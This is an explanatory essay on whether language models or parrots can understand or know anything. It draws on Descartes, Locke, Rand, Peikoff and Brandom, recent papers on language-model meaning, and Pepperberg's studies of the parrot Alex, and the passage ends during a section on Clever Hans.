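# Can a computer or a parrot understand or know anything?

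## What do "understand" and "know" mean, and why are machines compared with parrots?

Philosophers of mind and language ask whether a computer or a parrot can understand or know anything. A child, a parrot, a talking calculator and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can all produce the true sentence "two plus two is four". Many philosophers would say that the child understands the sentence and knows that it is true, and that the parrot and the calculator do neither, but they agree less about the language model.

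A child, a parrot, a calculator and a language model can all produce "two plus two is four", but they differ in what else they can do. A child who has learned to count can put two pairs of blocks together, find four, and object when an adult says five. A child who has only picked the sentence up from a rhyme can do none of this and is, for now, in the same position as the parrot. The parrot learned a string of sounds from its owner, and would say "two plus two is five" if the owner had taught it that instead. The calculator also gets 317 plus 482 right, and its answers do not depend on what its owner believes, but it can do nothing with blocks. A language model can give the sum, turn it into a story about apples, translate it into Turkish and explain what is wrong with "five". People disagree about whether this is more of what the calculator does or the same kind of thing the child does.

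### Saying, understanding and knowing

Saying a true sentence takes only the right words in the right order. Understanding the sentence means grasping its meaning, which is different from knowing that it is true. Anyone who reads English understands "the number of stars in the galaxy is even", but nobody knows whether it is true. Conversely, a pupil who hears from a reliable physics teacher that a sentence about quantum fields is true may know that it is true but have almost no idea what it means. It is doubtful, though, that the pupil knows the fact it states.

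Philosophers call knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is the capital of France, propositional knowledge, as distinct from knowing how to swim or knowing one's neighbour. They usually take it to require a true belief that is held on good grounds or formed reliably, so a lucky guess at a capital city does not count. A calculator is difficult to classify by this standard because it is more reliable at arithmetic than any child, but it is hard to say that it believes anything.

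Understanding is harder to define. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, argues that nobody has explained, without circularity, when well-formed behaviour amounts to a grasp of meaning. He adds that each of us is sure of our own understanding without any test, but has only outward signs of anyone else's. A claim that a machine does or does not understand is therefore incomplete without a standard for understanding. The standard might be suitable answers, correct conclusions, a connection between words and the things they stand for, or a conscious experience of getting the point. One system could meet some of these standards and fail others.

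Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, without regard to what they mean. "Two plus two is four" and "two plus two is five" have the same syntax, while "plus is two four two" breaks the rules of English. A typesetter who can't read Greek can still spot an upside-down Greek letter. Semantics is the meaning of the symbols, including what they stand for in the world. "Paris" stands for a city, and "four" for a number. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris, or about Atlantis, which does not exist. Despite the name, intentionality has no special link with intending to do things.

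A concept is a general idea, such as red or animal, that lets whoever has it classify things and draw conclusions about them. The English philosopher Locke gives an example in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay* of 1690. A child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold will call the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". A second child has also noticed that the metal is heavy, a third that it melts, and a fourth that it can be hammered into a new shape. All four use the same word and could say the same true sentence with it, but each has a different idea in mind. If a concept is what gives a word its meaning for a speaker, understanding can be partial.

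### Descartes, Locke and the talking bird

The French philosopher Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), treated machines and parrots together because he thought that animals were machines. He wrote that if somebody built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, we could not tell it from the animal. But he proposed two tests that would distinguish a machine in human shape from a real person.

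One test concerns speech. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, and even one that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out that you have hurt it when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine that arranges its words in ever new ways to answer whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The other test concerns action. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it did not act from knowledge. Descartes held that reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and he thought no machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

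Descartes went on to argue that animals fail the same tests. Magpies and parrots can utter words as we do, but they cannot speak in a way that shows they understand what they say. Their organs are not the cause, because people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs to make themselves understood. He concluded that animals have no reason at all, because speech takes so little reason that otherwise the best parrot should speak as well as the dullest child. This conclusion rests on two large assumptions, that reason is either wholly present or wholly absent and that speech is the sign of it. He also argued that animals' skills are too uneven to come from reason. Some animals beat us at certain tasks but show no ability at others, much as a clock made of wheels and weights measures time better than we do. The clock example shows that excelling at one task is poor evidence of a mind, but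 it does not show that uneven ability is evidence against one, and people's abilities are uneven too.

Machines that utter words were later built. *The Automaton Speaker*, an 1844 editorial in a Philadelphia medical journal, describes a figure in the likeness of a bearded Turk, with a rubber tongue and larynx, that greeted a visitor by name and apologised for its slow enunciation. It spoke when someone played on sixteen keys, so any understanding behind the apology was the player's. Descartes could easily have explained this machine, but he did not say what we should conclude about one that gave a fitting reply to anything people said, because he thought there could never be one. His complaint about parrots was that they cannot hold a conversation, so anyone who calls a fluent machine a parrot needs a different complaint.

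Locke granted that parrots can learn to make articulate sounds distinctly enough, but denied that this makes them capable of language. He held that a speaker must also use the sounds as signs of ideas in his own mind, and that a word without an idea behind it signifies nothing. For language to be of much use, some words must stand for general ideas, since a separate name for every single thing would be unmanageable. Locke thought that people also use words without ideas. We learn many words before we have the ideas that go with them, so adults as well as children speak some words "no otherwise than parrots do". On this view, the same speaker may parrot some words and mean others.

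In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke also copied out a traveller's story about an old parrot in Brazil. Prince Maurice, who governed there, had heard that the bird could hold a conversation, and he sent for it although he did not believe this. When his companions asked the parrot what it thought the prince was, it answered that he was some general or other. It told him where it came from and that it belonged to a Portuguese. It said that it looked after the chickens, and when the prince laughed, it replied that it knew very well how to do so and made the noise people use to call them. The prince did not speak the language it spoke, but he questioned two interpreters separately and they gave him the same account.

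The story is very weak evidence about parrots, and the prince himself said that much of what people told about the bird was false. Locke used it to ask whether this parrot and all its kind, if they had always talked like that, would not have passed for a race of rational animals, though still for parrots and not for men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* take the passage as a sign that he was open to persons who are not human, so his objection to ordinary parrots was not that they are birds.

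It is less clear whether Locke would have said the same of a machine. Descartes held that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to John Locke*, Locke thought that thinking matter is no harder to comprehend than a thinking immaterial substance, but that God would have to add the power of thought to either. He also held that bare matter could not produce a thinking being by itself. His view therefore allows for thinking matter but doesn't explain how an engineer could build it.

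Parrots came up early in the debate about whether computers can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) rejected the common usage of words as a way to settle whether machines can think. He replaced the question with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in a written exchange. The philosopher Mays replied in *Can Machines Think?* that common usage matters, because by "machine" we mean something with no inner life. If a machine announced that it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. He added that Locke and Descartes had already said we would be reluctant to credit a parrot with conscious thought, even if it talked and argued like a man. Their passages on parrots do not support this. Descartes thought no parrot could talk and argue that way, and Locke expected people to call such a bird "a very intelligent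 rational parrot".

Mays had a better argument. Thoughts and feelings can cause someone to write a sonnet, but it does not follow that every sonnet has thoughts and feelings behind it; a bank of relays might have produced it. The same argument applies to chatbots. *AI and its consequences for the written word*, a 2024 paper, says it is logically invalid to infer intelligence from well-formed text, though the conclusion may be correct. People seldom infer intelligence from a computer that prints thousands of correct decimals, but a chatbot gives them the feeling that somebody is there.

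### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, include common words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow. In Silver's example, after "The capital of France is", the probability might be 0.85 for "Paris" and 0.03 for "located". During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

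At this stage the model only continues text. If someone asks for its first name, it may respond by asking for a last name, because such questions appear together in the training data. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of its replies, and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or computer code that must pass a test. Many models also accept images, which the system converts into numbers that the network processes along with the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can also wrap the model in another program, called a harness, which calls outside tools and returns the results to the model. The answer "Two plus two is four" may therefore come from the model's weights alone or from a calculator it used.

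### The comparison as an argument

Since 2021 critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they join word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Set out in steps, the comparison with parrots runs like this:

1. A parrot can say true things without understanding them.
2. A machine that says true things is like the parrot in the respect that explains why the parrot does not understand them.
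3. So the machine does not understand what it says.

The conclusion follows if the shared feature is enough by itself to rule out understanding. The claim about parrots looks safe, because one bird with one memorised sentence would prove it. But it leaves open whether some parrots understand some of their words, which only tests on parrots can settle. If some do, then being a parrot does not explain a failure to understand, and we have to ask how a given bird learned a given word.

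The argument depends mostly on the claim that machines are like parrots. If this means, as Descartes had in mind, that neither can give fitting replies to new remarks, then it is true of the calculator and the automaton of 1844 but seems false of language models. Silver gives the example of a probability puzzle about red and blue balls in boxes. When the puzzle is reworded with cyan and purple spheres in containers, a model still reaches the right answer of one half, although its training data probably contained no such puzzle with those words. This is a guess about the training data, and the puzzle is easy, so the example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. Still, no parrot does anything like this. Descartes also expected machines to fail because they would need a separate part for each task, but a language model uses the same network for the puzzle, the sonnet and the sum.

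Suppose instead that the comparison is meant in Locke's sense, that there are no ideas behind the words. The likeness may then be real, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two sides disagree about whether a machine has anything that deserves to be called an idea. Parrots and machines also differ in their experience of the world and their use of words. A parrot that says "nut" has seen and eaten nuts, while a model trained only on text has done neither. But the model can use "nut" correctly alongside "shell", "tree" and "allergy", which is far more than a bird shows by repeating the word. Calling the machine a parrot may therefore suggest that it has more contact with the world, and less command of words, than it does. These differences don't prove that the machine understands, since something can be unlike a parrot and still understand nothing.

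The argument is only about understanding. To conclude that the machine does not *know* that two plus two is four, we must also assume that nobody can know what they do not understand. This is plausible if knowledge requires belief and belief requires some grasp of what one believes. Someone who judges knowledge mainly by reliability might reject the assumption and say that the calculator has a kind of knowledge but no understanding. A machine could also understand the sentence and still not know that it was true, if it had reached it by a lucky guess.

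## What does a conceptual mind have that a talking parrot lacks?

Anyone who compares a machine to a parrot needs to explain what the parrot lacks. One common answer is a conceptual mind, which thinks with concepts instead of only reacting to what it senses. Two schools of philosophy give this answer and use a parrot to explain it, but they disagree about what having a concept involves. Objectivism, the philosophy of the Russian-American novelist Ayn Rand, ties concepts to things a person has perceived. Inferentialism, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed from Wilfrid Sellars's work, ties them to the conclusions a person can draw. A parrot with one memorised sentence fails both standards, but a language model may meet one and fail the other.

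### Rand's theory of concepts

Rand's theory, set out in *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* (1966), starts from perception. A child sees several tables, notices that they resemble one another in shape and differ from chairs and beds, and comes to treat them as members of one group. Rand called these members "units" and used "integration" for the step that joins them into a single idea. The idea leaves out the exact height and width of each table, although every table must have some height and some width. It therefore covers tables the child has never seen, and the word "table" lets the child think about all of them at once. We later build concepts such as justice, which have no instances to look at, out of simpler concepts formed from perception.

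Gregory Salmieri, in a note for the Ayn Rand Society, collects Rand's remarks on parrots. She wrote that a parrot learns to "speak" by memorising sounds, whereas a child learns by grasping what kinds of things the words stand for. Rand thought that memorising a definition is not enough to grasp a concept. One also has to retrace at least part of the process that formed the concept and connect it with some of its units (the particular things it refers to). By this standard, a pupil who can recite the definition of a mammal but cannot connect it with dogs, whales or other animals has learned it as a parrot would.

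Most of these remarks are about people. In her 1970 essay "The Comprachicos", Rand described a kind of person for whom abstract words are little more than noises that others make, and wrote that such a person has not, strictly speaking, learned to speak. Locke also thought people parrot some of their words. Rand added that a concept takes continuing mental work, so people who once learned a word properly can lapse into parroting it.

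A parrot that says "red" only when it sees something red is a harder case for her than one that recites a sentence, because it has perceived red things and has a sound that goes with them. It may still lack the integration, an idea of red that covers every red thing and that it can use when none is in front of it.

### Peikoff on claims without evidence

Leonard Peikoff, Rand's student and the main expositor of her philosophy, called an assertion arbitrary if the speaker has no evidence for it, either from observation or from theoretical argument. In the passages that the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Arbitrary* reprints, he compares such an assertion to the noises of a parrot and holds that we should treat it as though nobody had spoken. In *The Arbitrary as Neither True Nor False*, he says that an arbitrary claim is not knowledge and is neither true nor false.

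Peikoff wanted to refute the view that we must treat whatever we cannot disprove as possible. If a man announces for no reason that an invisible creature lives in the cellar, Peikoff thinks we have no duty to search the cellar or even to say "perhaps". Salmieri explains that Rand never wrote that such claims are neither true nor false. Peikoff said it in his 1976 lectures, which she attended and endorsed as an accurate presentation of her philosophy. Another associate, Nathaniel Branden, came close in 1963, when he wrote that an assertion without rational grounds has no cognitive content.

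Peikoff gives the example of someone who recites "two plus two equals four" as a memorised lesson, without understanding it or seeing any reason for it. He holds that this person has not uttered a truth, because truth is a relation between an idea and reality, and the reciter expresses no idea that could be true.

The obvious objection is that a sentence such as "two plus two equals four" is true whether a mathematician, a reciter or a parrot says it. A visitor who could not add might even learn the sum from the parrot. Peikoff replied that the same sounds can express a truth when they come from a speaker who knows their meaning and the reasons for them. Salmieri adds that the objection places meaning in the sounds themselves. Wind could trace the same marks in sand, and nobody would think the wind had made a statement. A listener can supply the missing meaning, which is why a parrot's words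 seldom sound like mere noise to us.

This reply deals well with the parrot. An objector who says the sentence is true by the conventions of English and an Objectivist who says the bird has asserted nothing can both be right. They disagree mainly about whether "true" applies to the sentence or to the thought behind it.

But the reciter neither understands the sentence nor has a reason to believe it. Peikoff also means his claim to cover people who understand a sentence but have no reason to believe it, and it is much less plausible for them. Suppose two astronomers who understand the question argue, with no evidence, about whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even or odd. If someone could count the stars, we would learn which astronomer had been right. Peikoff allows that the words may express a truth once there is evidence for them, but he says that this is a new situation. That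 would mean the count did not settle the astronomers' original argument, which is hard to believe.

Salmieri defends Peikoff with a test. He says that if you treat an arbitrary claim as a serious hypothesis and ask what follows from it, you'll find that its meaning keeps shifting. One of his examples is a politician who claims that a failed mail-order business still exists. When an interviewer presses him, the politician stretches the business's name to cover his other dealings in the same goods. Salmieri concludes that the words had no specific meaning. A reader replied that the politician knew what the words meant and was dodging the question, which is a simpler explanation. The test also fails for the claim that the number of stars is even, because that claim always implies that one could sort the stars into pairs with none left over.

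Peikoff's claim rests on Rand's view that meaning cannot be separated from evidence, because we form and maintain concepts by attending to evidence. Most philosophers think instead that we can understand a claim before asking whether there is any reason to believe it. They can still agree with Peikoff that neither astronomer *knows* anything about the number of stars. The example of the reciter supports the narrower conclusion that a speaker who understands nothing asserts nothing.

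### Objectivists on computers

Rand applied the computing maxim "garbage in, garbage out" to the human subconscious. Later writers she influenced have discussed machines themselves. McGath's *Consciousness Without Biology and Its Consequences* (1991) treats whether computers can think as a scientific question. Tracinski's *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024) links fears about AI to a mistaken view of consciousness.

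Blunter statements appear on the forum of the Objectivist philosopher Harry Binswanger, in a thread that Kauble (2023) began by proposing a chatbot that would learn only from Rand's writings. One member, Jim Allard, replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not think, so it cannot give an objective answer and only rearranges the information it has received. Another, Jim Hanson, objected even to the word "information" and called the output a "simulacrum" of it. Both men spoke for themselves, not for Binswanger, and neither argued from Rand's theory of concepts. *Can the Objectivist Epistemology Revolutionize Language Models?* (2025), a post on the same forum, is more hopeful about machines in general. Its writer wanted to build a program that does something analogous to concept formation, but had not worked out how.

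Rand's theory supplies the argument that the forum members left out. A model trained only on text has processed the word "table" in millions of sentences but has never perceived a table. It has definitions of tables and other writing about them, but no units to integrate. In Rand's terms, it has learned words from other words, which is the method she attributed to parrots. On her theory, then, the model asserts nothing when it prints "two plus two is four", even if it adds a correct proof. A reader may still find a truth in the printed words, as the visitor did in the parrot's.

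A camera would give the model pictures of tables, but this would probably not change an Objectivist's mind. Rand thought of perception and integration as things a conscious mind does, so a defender of her theory could answer that the camera produces numbers and that nobody inside the machine sees anything.

### Brandom's parrot

Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has more than once introduced his view of mind and language with a question about a parrot. Brandom asks what the difference is between a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" when it sees something red and a human being who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Unlike Peikoff's parrot, which recites, this one says words that fit what is in front of it, and Brandom lets us suppose that it is exactly as accurate as the human being.

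In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom takes from Sellars' essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" the view that observing that something is red requires two abilities. The first is to respond to red things reliably and differently from how one responds to other things. This ability is necessary but very common. Thermostats and land mines respond to their surroundings, and so does a piece of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. The second ability is to use the response in reasoning, as something that supports some claims, excludes others and may itself need support.

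A talking thermometer says "thirty degrees" when the air is at thirty degrees. We can conclude from this that the butter will melt, but the thermometer can't. A parrot says "that's red" when its owner holds up a tomato. According to Brandom, the parrot does not treat "red" as implying "coloured", following from "scarlet" or ruling out "green", so the noise means nothing to it, though it may mean something to us. A child who says "that's red" can also reason with the word. If we tell her that a closed box contains a scarlet ball, she can work out without looking that the ball is red and not green. If a friend says that the tomato is green, she knows that she and her friend cannot both be right.

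Sellars's story about a tie shop illustrates the difference. John, who works there, can tell green ties from blue ones by looking. Then the shop installs electric lights, and under them some blue ties look green to him. When he discovers this, he stops saying "it's green" indoors and learns to say "it looks green". He is still inclined to call the tie green, but he holds back because he has a reason to distrust his eyes. A parrot with the same inclination would keep saying "green", just as a thermometer in direct sunlight keeps giving a reading higher than the air temperature.

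In this theory, the meaning of a sentence is its inferential role, which consists of the conclusions it supports and the reasons that support it. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism*, Brandom (2018) describes the main idea as explaining meaning through inference instead of representation. He calls the capacity for concepts sapience and contrasts it with sentience, the awareness we share with many other animals. A parrot is sentient and a thermometer is not, but in Brandom's account both lack sapience.

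Critics have questioned whether the line is so sharp. Oliver, who reviewed Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* in the London Review of Books, describes Brandom's aim as finding a single, all-or-nothing feature that separates us from both thermostats and parrots. Yet children acquire the inferences gradually. A two-year-old may call tomatoes red for months before she can say that red is a colour, and picking the day when the noise becomes a word seems arbitrary. Musser (2011), in *Articulating Animals*, accepts much of Brandom's account of what is special about human beings but objects to grouping animals with machines. He argues that animals can make inferences implicitly, without being able to state them. If so, a parrot might treat red as excluding green in its behaviour without being able to say so.

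### The parrot in reverse

Brandom's parrot responds to red things but draws no inferences. A language model that has learned only from text is almost the reverse. If told that there is a scarlet ball in a box, it will answer that the ball is red, that it is coloured and that it is not green, but it has never responded to a red thing.

Rand holds that a word has meaning only through its link to things someone has perceived, so a language model is further from having a concept than a parrot is. Inferentialists reply that even iron has such a link to its surroundings, and that having a concept requires being able to make inferences with it. By that measure, the model is closer than the parrot.

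Even if a text-only model is closer than the parrot to having a concept, it may still lack it. In the theory that Brandom draws from Sellars, a report without inferences is "blind", an inference without reports is "empty", and neither is a move in a language. A text-only model would then fail as surely as the parrot, because its inferences are not connected to reports. The theory allows for theoretical concepts, which we can apply only by inference, but it requires that some of a speaker's concepts be tied to what the speaker can observe.

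Other philosophers drop this requirement. As van Duijn and colleagues report, Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen a quark or a prime number. We understand them mostly through their relations to other things, and a text can teach those relations. If the same is true of "red", a text-only model can have the concept. The charge of emptiness is much weaker against a model that also accepts images, since it can say that a tomato in a photograph is red and then draw the right conclusions. An inferentialist could therefore credit such a model with the concept of red while an Objectivist still refused, even if they agreed completely about what the model does. Leighton argues similarly in *Do LLMs Speak?* that whether a model has said something when it outputs "The capital of France is Paris" depends on the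 theory of language we apply.

Some critics deny that the model's words have an inferential role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the patterns in a model do not resemble the reasoning that the theory describes, and that the theory presupposes non-linguistic representations of the world, which models lack. The second objection is in some tension with the paper's account of experiments in which researchers found structured representations of space and time inside language models. The first assumes that inferential role depends on how a system works inside. But Brandom describes it as a practical mastery of what follows from what, and a very different mechanism might achieve that.

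In *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that a language model cannot plausibly have those intentions. They then consider whether a word's role in inference could give it meaning instead. The best case for this is a logical word such as "and", whose meaning seems to consist of two rules. From two statements you may infer the statement that joins them with "and", and from the joined statement you may infer either part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that models obey these rules, but reply that the rules connect propositions, which can be true or false, and that a model's outputs do not express propositions. This reply depends on their earlier argument about intentions. An inferentialist has no reason to accept the reply, because inferentialists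 explain what it is to express a proposition in terms of the inferences themselves.

### Making inferences and being bound by them

Even if a model draws the right conclusions from "red", many inferentialists deny that it understands the word, because they think understanding involves more than making inferences. When the child says that the tomato is red, she takes on a commitment. If a friend shows her that it is green, she has to defend what she said or take it back, and other people may blame her if she does neither. Brandom notes that Sellars did not carefully separate this endorsement of a claim from the claim's place in a network of inferences. The distinction matters for language models because they might draw the right inferences without committing themselves to any claim.

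Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, restates a case against the models that he first made in 2025. He distinguishes following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. The planets move in accordance with the laws of physics, but they cannot make mistakes. According to Sambrotta, a model likewise conforms to patterns of good inference without being answerable to them. The norms it has mastered concern which words tend to follow which, not which claims follow from which. He doesn't think that training a model on people's judgements of its replies changes this. Adults treat a child who gets something wrong as responsible for what she said, whereas a developer only adjusts the model until its output improves.

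Sambrotta concludes that a chatbot's statements are simulations of assertions. He rejects the alternative that the chatbot speaks on someone's behalf, as a press officer does for a minister, because usually nobody in particular vouches for what it says. He also rejects the comparison of chatbots to small children who are partway to making assertions, because he thinks chatbots respond to a different kind of norm.

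*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's idea that speakers keep score by tracking what each person has committed himself to and is entitled to claim. On this view, models propose possible moves in a conversation, and people decide what those moves are worth. Yet a chatbot can point out that a user's latest claim contradicts one he made ten minutes earlier, which looks very much like keeping score. The paper has to say that this does not count because the chatbot makes no commitments of its own.

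On the other side, Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience", published in April 2026, takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta cites it for the proposal that a system could have conceptual understanding without conscious awareness. If sapience consists in mastery of inferences, and a creature such as Brandom's parrot can be sentient without being sapient, an inferentialist may naturally ask why the reverse should be impossible. Sambrotta answers that models lack more than sentience, because nobody can hold them to account.

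Reto Gubelmann has argued that training on human feedback brings models into norm-governed practices. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that inferentialism requires an agent who can give and ask for reasons, make commitments and bear responsibility, and that models are systems people use within a practice, not participants in it. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position in between, which Belshaw quotes in the title of *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*.

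The dispute is about what it takes to be bound by a norm. If it takes a stable disposition to accept correction, withdraw mistaken claims and infer what follows from the claims one makes, a model could have that disposition, and we can test for it. If being bound by a norm is a social status, as Brandom's followers tend to say, it depends partly on how people treat the model. People already demand that chatbots justify their answers and complain when the chatbots contradict themselves. Sambrotta would call this make-believe, but he needs a reason that doesn't already assume the chatbot is not a participant. One possible reason is that a commitment has to last. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't be held to what it said yesterday, although developers can give it a record of earlier conversations.

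Two recent papers try to test for this difference. In one, *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) took a short answer from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He asked the model to restate its position in morally loaded terms and gave it an invented research finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model remained coherent and talked about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. This is the right kind of test, but one answer from one model shows very little, and many people would do no better.

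*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents its experiments as an illustration of Sambrotta's thesis. The experiments compared how often a language model's actions worked with how often its explanations were correct, on two kinds of technical task. In compiler optimisation, the tuning of the program that turns source code into machine instructions, the actions did better than the explanations by 31 percentage points. In choosing settings for training a neural network, the explanations did better by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The uncertainty is large (the confidence interval for the total swing of 61 points runs from 33 to 91), and the results may not hold for other tasks. They suggest that a model's explanations do not always match the reasons for its actions. But people also give sincere but mistaken explanations of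 their own behaviour, and we do not conclude that they do not understand the words they use.

The demand for commitment seems to fit asserting and knowing better than it fits understanding. An actor who shouts on stage that the castle is burning commits himself to nothing, but he understands the line. Brandom can answer that the actor can make real claims offstage, and that someone who could never commit himself to anything would not understand the line. On Sambrotta's view, a language model can never commit itself to anything. But if he is wrong about what commitment requires, a model that can see and draw the right conclusions meets the inferentialist standard for understanding "red", though it may still be mistaken about whether a particular tomato is red.

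## Do real parrots understand any of the words they say?

Peikoff and Brandom describe imaginary parrots. It is harder to judge whether real parrots understand words, because scientists have taught a few of them to answer questions about objects the birds had never handled. The best known is Alex, an African grey that the American scientist Irene Pepperberg began studying in 1977.

### How Alex learned his words

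Early attempts to teach birds meaningful speech mostly failed. Pepperberg (2021), in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication*, blames the rewards. Trainers kept the birds hungry and paid for every word with food, so each word became a request for food, whatever it was supposed to mean. In 1975 the biologist Dietmar Todt had more success with grey parrots, which picked up phrases within days by watching two people talk. But the phrases had no meaning for the birds, and each bird would answer only its own trainer. Pepperberg changed Todt's technique and kept its name, the model/rival method. A session goes as follows:

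1. Two people sit with the parrot and an object that interests it, such as a key. One of them, the trainer, holds up the key and asks the other, "What's here?"
2. The second person says "key", and the trainer gives praise and hands over the key. This person is a model for the parrot to copy and also its rival for the key and the trainer's attention.
3. Now and then the model gives a wrong or mumbled answer on purpose. The trainer scolds, hides the key for a moment and asks again.
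4. The two people swap roles, which shows the parrot that anyone can ask and anyone can answer.
5. The trainer asks the parrot. Even a rough attempt at the word earns the key, and the trainer then asks for a clearer one.

The parrot receives the thing it has named, so it gets no other reward that it could take the word to mean. But this makes naming a key look the same as asking for one, so Pepperberg taught Alex to say "I want" before a request. He could then name a dull object, throw it away and ask for a nut. He eventually had words for more than 100 objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to eight.

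To find out which parts of the method mattered, Pepperberg removed them one at a time. Two young grey parrots, Alo and Kyaaro, each learned two words from live sessions but neither of the two they heard only on audiotape. With Alex, she kept the two people but took away almost everything that could give the words a meaning. She wanted him to recite a number line of eight sounds, adapted from Korean to keep them separate from the English number words he already knew. The people recited the sounds in reply to "Say number?" while holding a sheet of printed numerals, with no objects to count.

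Alex learned the string in nine months and produced it whenever he heard "Say number?", but he could not do anything else with it. Even after the trainers showed him how the sounds matched sets of objects, he could not say the first three sounds for three objects. His slowness is weak evidence that he didn't understand the string, since he took just as long to learn one of the words he could use. His failure to use the string is stronger evidence, because he could already label quantities in English. Pepperberg concludes that the training had taught him to mimic the sounds without understanding them. Another possible explanation is that he had no use for a second set of number words. Either way, he repeated some words by rote and used others to answer questions.

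### Same, different and none

A bird that says "key" when it sees a key may be doing no more than Brandom's parrot. The psychologist David Premack had proposed a harder test, which he expected only primates to pass. The animal must recognise how two things are alike or different, and apply the same idea to things it has never seen. Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot*, gave Alex a version of this test.

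An examiner showed Alex two objects, such as a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" Alex had to name a category, either "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. For the two triangles, "color" was the right answer to "What's different?", and "green" was wrong. He had trained only with red, green and blue triangles and squares made of wood or rawhide.

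Alex was right at the first attempt in 69 of 99 trials (70%) with new pairs of fairly familiar objects, and in 79 of 96 (82%) with pairs that included much stranger objects. A bird that picked one of the three words at random would have scored 33%. Some of the strange objects, such as a pink woollen pompom, had colours or materials that he probably had no words for, so he could not have memorised the answers. Pepperberg suggests that he did better with new objects because he got to keep them as a reward, and new things were more interesting to chew.

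Alex could still have answered correctly without understanding the questions. In training, "What's same?" usually came with objects that shared only one attribute, and "What's different?" with objects that differed in only one, so a bird could ignore the question and name the attribute that stood out. To rule this out, the examiners sometimes showed him a yellow and a blue wooden triangle and asked "What's same?" A bird that ignored the question would answer "color", but the right answers were shape and material. Alex gave one of the right answers on his first attempt in 49 of 55 such trials, or 89%, compared with the 67% expected from guessing among the three attributes.

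A second study, *Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, 1988), added pairs that were identical and pairs that had nothing in common. The right answer was "none" when Alex was asked "What's different?" about an identical pair or "What's same?" about a completely dissimilar pair. He scored between 81% and 84% with familiar objects and between 73% and 78% with unfamiliar ones. Choosing randomly among the four words would have scored 25%. "None" is hard to explain as a reaction to something in view, because it refers to an absence.

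These results fit badly with Rand's view that a parrot learns to speak by memorising sounds. Alex applied "color" to differences between colours he could not name, which looks like the step Rand called integration. A defender of Rand could say that he had only learned three responses to three kinds of visible difference, but he gave these responses for new objects and chose between them according to the question. We would say that a child who did the same had at least a rough concept of colour.

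### Number words

For people, understanding a number word includes being able to pick out the right quantity on hearing it. Pepperberg and Gordon (2005), in *Number comprehension by a grey parrot*, tested this in Alex by showing him several quantities at once, such as four, five and six blocks, each group in a different colour, and asking, "What color four?" He had no training on this question but answered correctly in more than 80% of trials, compared with about 33% for random choice among the three colours. The size of the blocks and the outline of the groups made no difference to his accuracy. He also said "none" when the requested quantity was missing.

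In a later test with jelly beans and nuts, experimenters showed Alex two collections, one after the other, and asked for the total. Pepperberg (2006) reports that he could add small quantities about as well as young children and other primates, but that he connected "none" with zero only to a limited extent.

Another experiment comes closer to showing the ability that Brandom says parrots lack, which is to use a word in reasoning. Pepperberg's *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* (2021) reports that Alex learned to name coloured plastic numerals from 1 to 6 with the same words he used for quantities, but no trainer showed him a numeral together with a set of objects. When someone held up two numerals and asked "What color number bigger?", he could answer. The plastic shapes do not show which number is bigger, so he seems to have gone from the shape to the word and from the word to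 the quantity. He later learned the numerals 7 and 8 and their place in the order, and worked out which quantities they stood for. This looks like inference, though a very short one and only about numbers.

### Could Alex have been reading his trainers?

Psychologists have distrusted animals that answer questions ever since Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the people around him, who unknowingly made tiny movements when he reached the right number of taps. Hans failed when he could not see anyone who knew the answer.

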